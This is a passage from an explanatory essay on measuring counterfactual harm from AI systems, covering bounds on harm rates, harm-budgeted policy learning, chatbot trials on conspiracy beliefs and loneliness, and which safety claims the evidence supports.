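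Sarvet and Stensrud question why w should ever exceed 1. Withholding a drug from someone it would kill saves a life, and so does giving it to someone it would save. The extra weight on harm seems to come from treating harm a doctor causes as worse than harm a doctor fails to prevent. Many people believe this, and the law often distinguishes between the two, but no clinical trial could show that the belief is correct.

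### Russian roulette and snakebites

*Russian roulette* (Gelman and Mikhaeil, 2024) shows how giving extra weight to harm can lead to an absurd decision. Someone who has to play Russian roulette can switch from a gun that kills one player in six to a gun that kills one in seven, and the results of the two guns are independent. Out of every 42 players, 30 would survive with either gun and one would die with either. Switching would save six and kill five. If killing one person counts as much as saving two, the harm from switching outweighs the benefit, so the player would have to keep the more dangerous gun.

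They then change the story without changing the numbers. An antidote for a deadly snakebite works for everyone except the one person in six who has a certain genetic condition. A new antidote fails only for the one in seven who have a different, unrelated condition. Switching to the new antidote would kill particular people whom the old one would reliably have saved. Gelman and Mikhaeil think extra weight on harm can make sense here, whereas in roulette the switch would hurt nobody in particular.

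They propose averaging out the randomness within each person before weighing harm against benefit. Switching guns lowers every player's chance of dying, so it harms nobody. This seems right for language models that choose their words partly at random. Replacing such a model with an identical copy turns some right answers into wrong ones by chance. A rule that counted harm twice as heavily as benefit would forbid the replacement, although nobody's chance of a good answer has changed.

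Trials of the guns and the antidotes would give the same death rates, so an analyst needs other information to tell whether chance or stable traits decide who dies. Even a stable trait may not matter. Gelman and Mikhaeil imagine a company that is about to lose every customer whose Social Security number is divisible by 6, and could instead lose those whose number is divisible by 7. Who leaves isn't random, but the customers who would leave don't differ from the others in any way that matters, so Gelman and Mikhaeil would treat the case as if chance decided.

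The snakebite case doesn't clearly support the counterfactual measure either. A patient who doesn't know their own genes has a better chance of surviving with the new antidote, and would presumably choose it. Giving harm extra weight is easier to defend when a company imposes a change on people who were doing well.

Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, defend the extra weight by applying the roulette numbers to a bail decision. One in six defendants would be rearrested if released without conditions, and one in seven if required to post cash bail. If the two outcomes are independent, bail prevents the rearrest of about 14% of defendants and causes the rearrest of about 12%. A judge might reasonably decide that the small net gain doesn't justify coercing people. But as the researchers acknowledge, a fixed penalty for every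 use of an option can also reverse a decision. A judge who simply counted detention as a drawback could release the same defendants without considering how many rearrests bail causes.

They also criticise Gelman and Mikhaeil's solution. The same table of gains and losses can be written as different formulas, and once probabilities replace yes-or-no outcomes, one formula ranks the safer gun higher and another ranks the more dangerous one higher. In a choice between two guns, the formula that sensibly ranks the safer gun higher always favours the better average, so the extra weight on harm makes no difference. The weight could still matter where a change raises some people's risk and lowers other people's.

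### Three treatments for tuberculosis

*Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) raises a different problem, which appears when there are more than two options. In its invented example, patients have latent tuberculosis, an infection that has not yet made them ill. The options are no treatment, strong antibiotics that cause nausea, and weak antibiotics with no side effects. Patients who take antibiotics but aren't cured develop a drug-resistant infection.

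| Outcome, with its score | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1. Death within a year | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Infection that resists strong antibiotics | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 3. Infection that resists weak antibiotics | 0 | 0 | 5/6 |
| 4. Latent tuberculosis | 5/6 | 0 | 0 |
| 5. Cure with side effects | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 6. Cure without side effects | 0 | 0 | 1/6 |
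| Average score | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Since trials would reveal only these shares, the Fréchet bounds give a range for each comparison.

| Change | Patients better off | Patients worse off |
|---|---:|---:|
| From no treatment to strong antibiotics | 1/2 to 2/3 | 1/3 to 1/2 |
| From strong to weak antibiotics | 1/2 to 2/3 | 1/3 to 1/2 |
| From no treatment to weak antibiotics | 1/6 to 1/3 | 2/3 to 5/6 |

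In the last row, the patients who are worse off are those whose tuberculosis would have stayed latent without treatment but who get a resistant infection with weak antibiotics. Five sixths of patients would have latent tuberculosis without treatment, and five sixths would get a resistant infection with weak antibiotics, so at least two thirds must be worse off.

A hospital that accepts any change that helps at least as many patients as it harms would switch from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones, which leave most patients worse off than no treatment. Sawant and Stensrud conclude that counterfactual harm is an inadequate basis for decisions when outcomes have more than two levels. Ranking treatments by average score can't produce a cycle like the hospital's, because each treatment has a single score. Here all three options have the same average score, so there is no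 interventionist harm.

But the average depends on how someone scores the outcomes. Sawant and Stensrud show that scores of 0, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10 put strong antibiotics first and no treatment last, while scores of 0, 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10 reverse the ranking of treatments. Both sets of scores rank the outcomes in the same order. The interventionist approach is consistent once the scores are fixed, but reasonable people could choose different scores and reach opposite conclusions.

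### How much of the objection survives

A circular ranking requires graded outcomes and at least three options, since two options cannot form a circle. With a yes-or-no outcome, ranking options by the share harmed minus the share helped always gives the same order as ranking them by their rates of bad outcomes, so no circle can arise.

The circle also depends on counting a small loss the same as a large one. The measure proposed by Richens and colleagues counts each loss by its size. Compared with no treatment, each patient harmed by strong antibiotics loses 2 points, and each patient harmed by weak antibiotics loses 1. The average harm is therefore between 0.67 and 1 point for strong antibiotics and between 0.67 and 0.83 for weak ones. Weak antibiotics may harm more people but do less harm in total.

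Defenders can also keep the baseline fixed. The hospital changed its baseline from no treatment to strong antibiotics between the two decisions. If it had measured both antibiotics against no treatment, strong ones would harm at most half of patients and weak ones at least two thirds, so reducing harm would not have justified the second switch.

Koch and colleagues give a more general defence. They prove that preferences about what would have happened can satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice, including the one that rules out circular preferences, if the decision-maker ranks complete descriptions of everyone's potential outcomes. On this view, the three comparisons in the tuberculosis example are separate problems, so they don't contradict one another. Someone who wants the best of the three treatments should evaluate them together, which always produces a consistent ranking.

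The drawback of this consistency is that the order of two options can depend on which third option is available. It also doesn't make the harm rate easier to measure. Koch and colleagues build on an earlier proof that a trial can determine the value of such a preference in every population only if the preference ignores how each person's potential outcomes are related. With two options, a preference that ignores this always leads to the same choice as some ordinary average. So when a developer chooses between releasing a system and keeping the old one, counterfactual harm can change the decision only if the decision depends on how each person's potential outcomes are related, which a trial can't generally reveal.

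The warning about changing baselines applies particularly to AI developers, because they often compare each new model only with the previous one. Anyone worse off with the third version than with the first must have been harmed by at least one of the two updates. The harm rate over a series of updates can therefore be as high as the sum of the separate harm rates. Ten updates that each harm 1% of users could leave up to 10% worse off than with the original.

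### What an auditor would report

An auditor's report on the health assistant would depend on which definition of harm the auditor accepts. An auditor who accepts the counterfactual definition would use the trial and usage logs together to report that the assistant harms between 3% and 8% of people compared with no assistant. The auditor would add that giving everyone the assistant is worthwhile throughout this range if causing one admission is less than 1.25 times as bad as preventing one is good. If causing one is more than 1.67 times as bad, giving everyone the assistant is not worthwhile anywhere in the range. Between those values, the answer depends on the true harm rate.

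Under Sarvet and Stensrud's approach, an auditor would report average effects for every group the company can recognise in advance. For the assistant, the report would show that admissions fall overall but rise among people who choose to use it. For outcomes on a scale, the auditor would publish the scores and show whether other reasonable scores change the ranking. The company would learn whom to warn, but the report would not include an upper limit on the number of people harmed.

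An auditor who uses the causal definition would investigate individual cases. They would read the transcripts and medical records of users who went to hospital and trace which admissions resulted from the assistant's advice, including any that would have happened anyway for another reason. They would also have to state the default level of wellbeing. Their count would leave out any injury whose history nobody could reconstruct.

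Gelman and Mikhaeil's approach suggests a fourth figure, the average increase in risk across everyone, counting people whose risk doesn't rise as zero. Nobody can observe each person's risk, but the lower bound on the harm rate is also a lower bound on this average. For the assistant, it is at least 3 extra admissions per 100 people.

An auditor can therefore report the lower bound without taking sides in most of this dispute. A lower bound above zero, as here, shows counterfactual harm to some people and a worse average for at least one group. The upper bound is more contentious, since Dawid and Senn would say that it limits a quantity with no bearing on any decision. But a company that says its product harms "almost nobody" is making a claim about that quantity, and average effects can't support the claim. A company that claims only that no group it examined did worse on average doesn't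 need the harm rate.

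## Choosing whom an AI system serves under a ceiling on harm

A developer can limit the harm rate without knowing it. A trial gives a ceiling on the harm rate for each group of people with the same covariates, so the developer can set a harm budget in advance and offer its system only where the ceilings fit within that budget. With a budget of 3%, and ignoring sampling error, the system can make at most 3% of people worse off in any population consistent with the trial. People who don't get the system keep the baseline, so it can't harm them.

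Offering the system to a random 3% of people would also keep harm within the limit, but it would help hardly anyone. The goal is to do as much good as possible within that limit.

### The best rule for a given budget

Suppose the health assistant's trial covered four groups of equal size, with the same overall admission rates as before.

| Group | b0 | b1 | Average gain (points) | Ceiling | Gain per point of ceiling |
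|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Heart disease | 20% | 14% | 6 | 14% | 0.43 |
| Asthma | 10% | 5% | 5 | 5% | 1.00 |
| Diabetes | 6% | 4% | 2 | 4% | 0.50 |
| No long-term illness | 4% | 9% | −5 | 9% | Negative |
| Everyone | 10% | 8% | 2 | 8% | 0.25 |

The company has a budget of 3%. It might start with heart patients, who gain the most on average. They make up a quarter of the population and their ceiling is 14%, so serving all of them would use 3.5%. The budget therefore covers only six sevenths of them. Serving that many lowers admissions in the whole population by 1.3 percentage points.

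The company does better if it starts with the patients who gain the most per point of ceiling. Asthma patients use 1.25 points of the budget and diabetes patients use 1 point. The remaining 0.75 points cover about a fifth of the heart patients, whom the company could choose by lottery. Admissions then fall by 2.07 points, slightly more than the 2 points from giving everyone the assistant, because the assistant raises admissions among people without an illness and the company no longer offers it to them. The ceiling falls from 8% to 3%.

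In general, the best rule divides the average gain for people with characteristics x, gain(x) = b0(x) − b1(x), by the ceiling on their harm rate, ceiling(x), and serves people whose ratio is above a cut-off. The company sets the cut-off as low as the budget allows, but never below zero. To see why no other rule does better, suppose a company serves some people with a ratio of 0.5 while leaving out others with a ratio of 1. Moving a tenth of a point of budget from the first group to the second loses 0.05 points of gain and adds 0.1. Such swaps increase the total gain until the company is serving people in order of their ratios. Ying Jin and Naoki Egami prove this result in *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*.

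For an uncommon outcome, the ceiling is b1(x), so the ratio equals b0(x)/b1(x) − 1. The rule therefore favours people whose risk falls by the largest proportion. Heart patients come last among those who benefit, although the assistant prevents more admissions per person in that group than in any other. The budget thus determines who has priority, even though it looks like a purely technical safeguard. *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions* (Scauda, Freidling and Zhao, 2026) connects priority orderings of this kind with theories of distributive justice.

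A company that wanted to serve as many people as possible within the budget would rank them by their ceilings alone, starting with the lowest. In the example, it would serve everyone with diabetes or asthma and then a third of the people without an illness, whom the assistant makes worse off on average. Maximising the number of users under a harm limit is therefore a poor substitute for maximising benefit.

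### Conformal policy learning, step by step

In practice, the company has to estimate b0(x) and b1(x). If it puts its estimates into the formulas and serves people until the estimated ceilings use up the budget, the true ceiling tends to exceed the budget, because this approach favors people whose risk the model underestimates. Jin and Egami found large overruns when they simulated this approach.

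Their own method, conformal policy learning, uses the model to rank people and the trial's recorded outcomes to decide where to stop. In a trial that assigns half of the participants to each group, it works as follows:

1. **Train a model.** The company uses one part of the trial to predict people's risks with and without the system. It ranks people by predicted gain per unit of predicted ceiling, and keeps the other participants for calibration.
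2. **Flag possible harm.** Nobody can see which participants the system would harm, so the method uses a proxy label. It flags participants who had the system and a bad outcome, and participants who had the baseline and no bad outcome. A person whom the system harms would get a flag in either group. Many other people get one too.
3. **Choose a trial arm for each kind of person.** Among heart patients, the method would flag the 14% of the assistant group who went to hospital, or the 80% of the control group who didn't. It keeps the arm with the lower predicted share of flags, here the assistant group, and drops heart patients in the other arm from the calibration data.
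4. **Calculate a p-value for each new person.** This is (1 + F) / (1 + n), where n is the number of calibration participants the method has kept, and F is the number of those with a flag who rank at least as high as the new person.
5. **Apply the threshold.** The company offers the system if the p-value is no larger than the budget. The version that maximises benefit also requires a positive predicted gain.

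The p-value tests the hypothesis that the system would harm this particular person. A small p-value means that few of the people the system might have harmed rank as high as this person. In more practical terms, it estimates how much of the budget the company would use by serving everyone down to this person in the ranking.

Suppose the company keeps 1,000 calibration participants and sets a budget of 2.5%. A new person with 24 flagged participants at or above their rank has a p-value of 25/1,001, just under 2.5%, and gets the assistant. With 25, the p-value would be 26/1,001, which is over the budget. In effect, the company serves everyone who ranks above the 25th flagged participant from the top.

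Choosing the right group matters because unnecessary flags use up the budget. If the company calibrated on heart patients in the control group, it would flag 80% of them and soon have to stop. For rare injuries, the method always keeps the group that had the system, because it would flag nearly everyone in the control group.

### Why the guarantee holds even if the model is wrong

If we added the new person to the 1,000 calibration participants and could see which of these 1,001 people the system would harm, we could list only those people, in order of rank.

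Under this method, the company serves the new person only if at most 24 flagged participants rank at least as high. The method flags every participant whom the system would harm, so at most 24 such participants can rank that high. If the company serves the new person and the system harms them, they must be among the 25 highest-ranked people whom the system would harm. The new person comes from the same population as the participants, so they are no more likely than anyone else to be in that group. The probability that they are both served and harmed is therefore at most 25 in 1,001, which is within the budget.

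This argument doesn't require accurate predictions or a large trial. If the model ranked people at random and 8% of calibration participants had flags, the company would reach the 25th flag about 31% of the way down the list. It would serve fewer people than with an accurate model, and not the ones who benefit most, but the limit would still hold. With an accurate model and a large trial, the method approaches the best rule described above.

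The argument depends on the design of the trial. A coin toss assigns each participant to one of two groups, and the method keeps only one of those groups for each kind of person. Everyone therefore has a 50% chance of entering the calibration data, whether or not the system would harm them. If some participants are more likely than others to get the system, the company has to weight participants to correct for this. The company also has to train the model on separate data, and the trial has to represent the people the system will serve.

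Usage logs don't give the same protection. With observational data like these, Jin and Egami have to assume that adjusting for the covariates removes all confounding. The limit then holds only approximately, in large samples, and only if the company correctly models either who gets the system or the outcomes. In their simulations, harm sometimes moderately exceeded the budget when both models were wrong.

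### A chatbot that argues against conspiracy beliefs

Jin and Egami tried the method on data from *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI*, a 2024 study by Costello, Pennycook and Rand. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and rated how strongly they believed it. Some then talked to a GPT model that tried to change their minds, while the others had a neutral conversation with it. The original study found that the persuasive conversations reduced belief by 20% on average and the effect lasted at least two months.

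In the new analysis, Jin and Egami counted a belief score below 50 after the conversation as a good outcome. They used 40% of participants for training, 40% for calibration and the remaining 667 for testing. The covariates included age, education, politics, trust in AI, initial belief and a numerical summary of the theory each person described. The ceiling on harm was 2.5%.

| Who gets the persuasive chatbot | People served | Estimated ceiling on harm | Standard error (points) | Estimated share ending below 50 |
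|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Everyone | 667 | 3.92% | 1.11 | 27.4% |
| Version that maximises benefit | 605 | 2.47% | 0.94 | 25.4% |
| Version that maximises people served | 615 | 2.07% | 0.86 | 25.0% |
| A random 2.5% of people | 16 | 0.10% | 0.02 | 10.4% |
| Nobody | 0 | 0% | 0 | 10.0% |

Both versions of the method served more than 90% of people and kept most of the benefit. The first mainly served people with firm initial beliefs, for whom the chatbot made a large difference and the estimated ceiling on harm was fairly low. Familiarity with AI and trust in it had little effect on whom the method chose.

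The two groups' averages alone would have given a much higher ceiling. Only 10% of people ended below 50 after a neutral conversation, so the persuasive chatbot could have harmed at most 10%. Using covariates lowered the ceiling to 3.92% because the bad outcome was very likely for some people and much less likely for others, such as those whose initial belief was weak, as in the earlier example with frail participants.

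The paper concludes that treating everyone violates the 2.5% limit, but the 3.92% it describes as the harm rate is, by its own formula, an estimated upper bound. The true harm rate could be zero, which is consistent with the trial's overall averages. It is also uncertain whether the upper bound exceeds 2.5%, since its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.7% to 6.1%. The intervals for the two selective versions also extend well above 2.5%, to about 4.3% and 3.8%.

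"Harm" is also defined narrowly here. It covers only people who ended at 50 or above after the persuasive conversation but would have ended below 50 after a neutral one. Someone whose score the chatbot raised from 60 to 95 wouldn't count. A company worried about strengthening beliefs that people already hold would need a different outcome, and the 2.5% limit wouldn't apply to it.

### An average limit, not a personal promise

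The budget is a share of the whole population, including people who don't get the system. If a company served a tenth of the population under a 2.5% budget, the system could harm up to a quarter of its users without exceeding the budget. A company that wants to tell users about their own risk should divide the ceiling by the share of people it serves. For the 605 people in the conspiracy test, this raises the figure from 2.47% to about 2.7%.

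A harm budget can also allow a much higher harm rate in some groups than in others. In the health assistant example, the 3% budget allows a harm rate of up to 5% among asthma patients or up to 14% among the heart patients who get the assistant, because the budget would still be met if all the harm fell on one of these groups.

Jin and Egami suggest calibrating separately within a group that needs its own guarantee. This protects the group but prevents the company from using the budget where it does the most good. With a separate 3% limit for each group, the company could serve 60% of asthma patients, 75% of diabetes patients and 21% of heart patients, and admissions would fall by 1.45 points instead of 2.07.

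Each separate limit also needs enough calibration data, because the smallest possible p-value with n calibration participants is 1/(1 + n). Under a 2.5% budget, a group needs at least 39 calibration participants before the company can serve anyone in it. For a limit of one injury per 10,000 people, the minimum is 9,999. The method keeps only about half of the participants it sets aside for calibration, so the company would need to set aside roughly 20,000, in addition to those it used for training.

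The guarantee averages over possible trials as well as people. Before the trial, the probability that the company will harm the next person is at most 2.5%. After the trial, the company has a specific rule, whose probability of harm may be above or below 2.5%. With 1,000 calibration participants and flags that match the true ceiling, the ceiling for the chosen rule would usually fall between 1.6% and 3.6%. A regulator who wanted confidence that a specific product met a 2.5% limit would have to require a lower budget or test the finished rule on new participants.

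### Methods that need more assumptions

*Trustworthy Policy Learning under the Counterfactual No-Harm Criterion*, by Li, Zheng and colleagues, also maximises benefit under a harm limit, but it relies on the earlier assumption that the two outcomes aren't negatively correlated among people with the same covariates. This lowers the ceiling for heart patients from 14% to 11.2% (14% × 80%), so the system can serve more people under the same limit. If the assumption is false, the real harm can exceed the limit, as it did in Jin and Egami's simulations, which deliberately paired outcomes in the most harmful way. Li, Zheng and colleagues' own simulations drew the two outcomes independently for people with the same covariates, apart from random noise, which suits their assumption.

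The experiments also tested an objective, common in online advertising, that counts purchases by people who saw an advert and ignores what they would have done otherwise. In data with 672 people, 65 of whom the intervention would harm, a system that maximised this objective harmed 64 of them on average, while one that maximised the average effect harmed 19. The choice of objective can therefore greatly change how many people a system harms, even before a company adds a harm limit.

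Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang (2022), in *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities*, replace the budget with a judgement about how bad harm is. With w as the weight on harm, as before, the value of serving a group is its average gain minus (w − 1) times its harm rate. Since a trial gives only a range for the harm rate, they choose the rule with the smallest possible loss compared with some alternative. With w = 1.5, the decision about heart patients depends on that alternative:

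- **Compared with serving nobody,** the company has to assume the highest harm rate, 14%. The value is 6 − 0.5 × 14 = −1, so it withholds the assistant.
- **Compared with serving everyone,** the greatest possible loss from withholding comes when the harm rate is zero. The value is then 6, so the company offers the assistant.
- **Compared with a perfectly informed decision-maker,** the company balances the two possible mistakes by using the middle of the range, 7%. The value is 2.5, so it offers the assistant.

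Like a harm budget, the first version serves a group if the group's gain divided by its ceiling on harm exceeds a threshold, which here is w − 1. In the example, the 3% budget ran out among heart patients, at a ratio of 0.43. If harm is as common as the data allow, that budget therefore treats causing an admission as about 1.43 times as bad as preventing one is good. Any budget that forces a company to turn away people who would benefit on average implies such a weight on harm, even if nobody has stated it.

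Ben-Michael and colleagues applied their method to right heart catheterisation, an invasive diagnostic procedure. The recommendations varied substantially with the weight given to harm and with the alternative. Rules that lowered the largest possible share of patients harmed raised the largest possible share whom doctors would fail to save. The method doesn't require an assumption about the correlation between outcomes, but its statistical guarantee is looser than Jin and Egami's. The guarantee allows for an error that depends on how well the method learns from the data.

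*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Li, Wu and Shi, deals with systems that make a series of decisions. In one example, four patients can have surgery or medication at each of two stages. Choosing surgery both times gives the highest total outcome, 30, but surgery leaves patients worse off than medication in half the cases. Using surgery only at the first stage reduces the total to 29 and the harm rate to a quarter.

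The method estimates a harm rate for each decision, subtracts a penalty from the recorded outcome, and trains a system on the adjusted outcomes. This resembles the penalty that Richens and colleagues proposed. To calculate the penalty, a developer has to choose a copula and a correlation, and assume that the records include everything that affected both the treatment and the outcome. The theory shows that harm under the trained system approaches its level under the best penalised policy, rather than a limit fixed in advance.

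Li, Wu and Shi tested this on records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients over 60 months. Ordinary training gave an average outcome of 6.06 and a harm rate of 26.8%. With the penalty, the harm rate fell to between 6.5% and 13%, and the average outcome fell to between 4.90 and 5.70, depending on the size of the penalty and the assumed correlation. All of these harm rates are estimates from the assumed model. The paper reports the same 26.8% for ordinary training at correlations of 0, 0.5 and 1, although its formula makes the harm rate depend on the correlation, so we can't tell from these results how much the harm rate under ordinary training would change under a different assumption.

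### The cost of withholding a system

A harm limit counts people whom the system makes worse off, but not people who miss out on its help. Without a limit, the company in the example would offer the assistant to all three groups with an illness, and admissions would fall by 3.25 points. With the 3% limit, they fall by only 2.07 points, which means about 11,800 more admissions in a population of a million. The limit also lowers the largest number of people the assistant might harm by 27,500. The trial identifies the number of extra admissions, but the 27,500 is a reduction in a worst case that may be far from the truth. If the assistant harms no heart patients, the limit leads to the extra admissions without preventing any harm.

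Li, Zheng and colleagues ran experiments that show how large this loss can be. They took the characteristics of people in two real datasets, one about home visits to families with infants and the other about job training, and simulated each person's outcomes with and without treatment. This let them count the people each rule actually harmed.

| | Home visits: net number helped | Home visits: number harmed | Job training: net number helped | Job training: number harmed |
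|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No harm limit | 158 | 19 | 584 | 114 |
| Limit, assuming no negative correlation | 84 | 10 | 237 | 43 |
| Limit, without that assumption | 49 | 6 | 114 | 17 |

The limits on harm were 13 people for home visits and 50 for job training. Without the assumption about correlation, the rule gave up 69% of the benefit for home visits and 81% for job training, and it harmed fewer than half as many people as the limits allowed. It gave up so much benefit because it guarded against a worst case that wasn't true.

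Limiting harm gave up much less benefit in the conspiracy test. Compared with treating everyone, the version that maximises benefit left out 62 people. Taking the estimates at face value, about 13 fewer people ended below 50, and the number whom the chatbot might have harmed fell by about 10. Even if it would have harmed all 10, leaving out the 62 is worthwhile only if harming one person is at least 2.4 times as bad as helping one is good. Sampling error is large, so the real figure could be quite different, but a developer could report this kind of calculation alongside any harm limit.

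The benefit lost by withholding an assistant is easier to overlook before its release than afterwards. If heart patients already use the assistant and the company takes it away, the baseline becomes continued access instead of no assistant, and a rule that looked cautious can look reckless. Withdrawing the assistant raises these patients' admission rate by 6 points on average and could harm up to 20% of them.

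Better information about users can reduce the conflict. Suppose a routine blood test divides the heart patients into two halves. The assistant lowers the admission rate from 20% to 4% in one half and raises it from 20% to 24% in the other. The average ceiling for heart patients is still 14%, since covariates rarely lower the ceiling for an uncommon outcome. But the company can now serve the half that benefits, along with everyone who has asthma or diabetes. Serving that half uses only 0.5 points of its budget. Admissions in the whole population would fall by 3.75 points instead of 2.07, with a ceiling of 2.75%.

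## Which safety claims the evidence supports

The evidence a company needs for a safety claim in an advert or regulatory filing depends on how the claim is worded. The company may need a trial of only about 3,000 people, with no control group, to claim that its assistant harms at most 0.1% of users, but claiming that it harms exactly 0.1% requires an assumption that nobody can test.

The table lists six claims that developers or their critics might make. The last column applies each claim to the health assistant, using the trial (10% of people were admitted without it and 8% with it) and the usage logs (13% were admitted when people chose for themselves whether to use it).

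| Claim | Data it needs | Assumptions it needs | Health assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms no one | No data can prove it, but trials and logs can refute it | Monotonicity, argued from how the system works | False |
| Harms at most x% | Outcomes of people given the system | These people represent everyone the claim covers | Supported for 8% |
| Harms at least x% | A randomised trial, alone or with logs | Any logs describe the same population as the trial | Supported for 3% |
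| No average harm in these groups | A randomised trial with enough people in every named group | None about individuals | False for current users |
| Harms exactly x% | One or more trials | A correlation, monotonicity, or effects that carry over between trials | Unknown |
| Harms fewer people than the last model | A trial of both models and a shared baseline | None if the two ranges don't overlap | Unknown without a third group |

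### What each claim needs

No finite sample can prove that a system harms no one, and a company can even make that claim impossible to refute. Kallus shows that if the company gives each group it can recognise whichever version does better on average for that group, the lowest harm rate consistent with the trial is zero, whatever the true rate is.

"Harms at least x%" is the most robust of the six claims because it requires no assumption about how a person's two outcomes are related. Few developers will want to make this claim about their own product, but a regulator or researcher can make it if the confidence interval lies entirely above x.

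"No average harm in these groups" is the safety claim developers are most likely to make with too little data. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a trial of Flourish, a wellbeing app, among university students. Loneliness fell faster among students with the app than in the control group, and the app's effects didn't differ significantly by demographics or initial mental health. These results are encouraging, but they don't show that every group did at least as well as its controls, because the test could fail to detect a small group that did worse.

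To support the claim, a company has to state the largest increase it would tolerate and show that each group's confidence interval for the increase lies entirely below that limit. Suppose 10% of a group have the bad outcome with or without the system, and the company wants to rule out an increase of more than 1 percentage point. To have an 80% chance of doing so at the usual 95% confidence level, it needs about 11,100 people with the system and as many without it. It needs the same numbers for each additional group it names.

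"Harms exactly x%" always depends on one of the assumptions discussed earlier, except in degenerate cases.

To support the last claim, that a new model harms fewer people than the old one, a company needs a trial that compares both models with a baseline, such as no AI. Companies already compare each model with its predecessor, but that comparison shows only which model has more bad outcomes. Suppose that 1% of people have the bad outcome with no AI, 4% with the old model and 2% with the new one. The old model must then harm at least 3% of people and the new one can harm at most 2%, so the claim is true.

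Now suppose that the rates of bad outcomes are 10% with no AI, 9% with the old model and 8% with the new one. The old model harms between 0% and 9% of people and the new one between 0% and 8%, so the new model might harm more people than the old one while also helping more. The company can say that bad outcomes are less common with the new model, but not that the new model harms fewer people.

### How many people a ceiling needs

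When a bad outcome is uncommon, the maximum share of people the system could have harmed is the share of people given the system who have that outcome, so a company can estimate this maximum without a control group.

Suppose that none of n people has the bad outcome. If the true rate were p, the chance of such a clean result would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The company can rule out, at 95% confidence, any rate that would make this chance less than 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for n gives:

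n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

For a limit of 0.1%, n is 2,995. So if about 3,000 people use the assistant for three months and none of them has the injury in question, the company can say that the assistant causes that injury in at most 0.1% of similar users within three months. A limit of one in 10,000 requires about 30,000 people, and one in a million requires about 3 million.

A company that plans for exactly 3,000 people may fail to show that its system is within the limit even when it is. If the true rate is 0.05%, comfortably within the limit, the chance of seeing no injuries is only 22%. A single injury raises the number of people needed to about 4,740, and three injuries raise it to about 7,750. The company should choose the sample size in advance, because someone who keeps adding people until the result looks good will pass too often.

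People who drop out matter more than the formula suggests. If the company loses touch with 30 of its 3,000 participants, it can't rule out that all 30 were injured, which would be 1% of the sample, ten times the limit it hoped to claim. To keep the 0.1% figure, it has to either assume that the missing people fared about as well as the rest or find them, for instance through hospital records.

This approach reveals little when the bad outcome is common. Loneliness scores, for example, rise and fall for many reasons. Suppose 45% of a chatbot's users are lonelier after a month, compared with 50% of a control group. The chatbot could still have caused the increase for up to 45% of its users. Testing a million people would make that ceiling very precise but wouldn't lower it. The company could report a much lower ceiling by measuring a rarer outcome, such as a very large rise in loneliness. That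 would be a legitimate claim about severe harm, but not about loneliness in general.

### A trial in which people gave up AI

Few trials compare people who use chatbots with people who don't, and *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026), a review of research on chatbots and wellbeing, finds little evidence on how the two groups differ. The best-known trial in this area, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), came from MIT and OpenAI. It assigned 981 people to nine combinations of text or voice and type of conversation for four weeks. Loneliness fell slightly on average, but every participant used a chatbot, so the fall could have been due to something else, such as the season. People who used the chatbot for longer each day ended up lonelier, but they had chosen how long to use it, so longer use may not have been the cause.

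A newer trial makes such a comparison by having people stop using AI. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. They randomly assigned each person to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses and checked whether people had sent messages to ChatGPT from any device.

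Loneliness fell by about a tenth of a standard deviation more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. People in the two-week group also reported more contact with others in person. Two weeks after the experiment they were still less lonely than the one-day group, by about 0.16 standard deviations. The trial supports a claim like this one:

Americans who use ChatGPT daily and would accept $40 a week to stop are slightly lonelier on average after two weeks if they keep using AI assistants than if they give them up.

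Even this claim needs some caution. The main result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.028). About 14% of the two-week group and 26% of the one-day group didn't complete the final survey, and some who completed it had used AI when they were meant to abstain. Zhao and colleagues also replaced the main statistical model they had registered in advance. They disclosed this and report that an analysis closer to the original plan, which also accounted for the dropouts, gave similar estimates.

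The trial does not support the claim that AI assistants make most of their users lonelier. Suppose loneliness scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, with averages a tenth of a standard deviation apart. By Makarov's limits for outcomes on a scale, AI could then make anywhere from 4% to 100% of people lonelier. It could make a few people much lonelier and barely affect the rest, or it could make everyone very slightly lonelier. Sampling error brings the lower limit close to zero.

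Participants' written responses can suggest how AI affects people's social lives, but they can't supply the missing harm rate. Of the responses from the two-week group, 41.5% described better social interactions during the experiment, 42.3% described little or no change, and 8.8% described worse or mixed ones. These participants were comparing two weeks without AI with their memory of earlier weeks. Some would have had a more sociable two weeks anyway, and some were probably inclined to credit an experiment that was paying them.

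The trial found no significant effect on participants' emotional state, but this would not support a company's claim that its AI has no such effect. At the later follow-up, giving up AI improved emotional state by an estimated 0.08 standard deviations, and the p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.07 to 0.22. The interval includes effects larger than the one on loneliness. Zhao and colleagues planned the trial's size to detect effects of at least 0.3, so smaller ones could easily go unnoticed.

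### What the rules ask for

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring a number. The European Commission's *Article 9* gives the current text of the Act's risk-management duty, which applies to systems classed as high-risk. Providers must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and make sure the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable". They must test each system before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". They must also use data gathered after release and consider whether the system is likely to adversely affect children or other vulnerable groups.

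A ceiling on harm would fit this language well. A provider could name an injury, set a limit of 0.1% and recruit 3,000 people. But the article doesn't specify a metric or an acceptable level of risk, or require a comparison with a baseline. A provider could choose a metric that involves no users, such as the model's error rate on a set of test questions.

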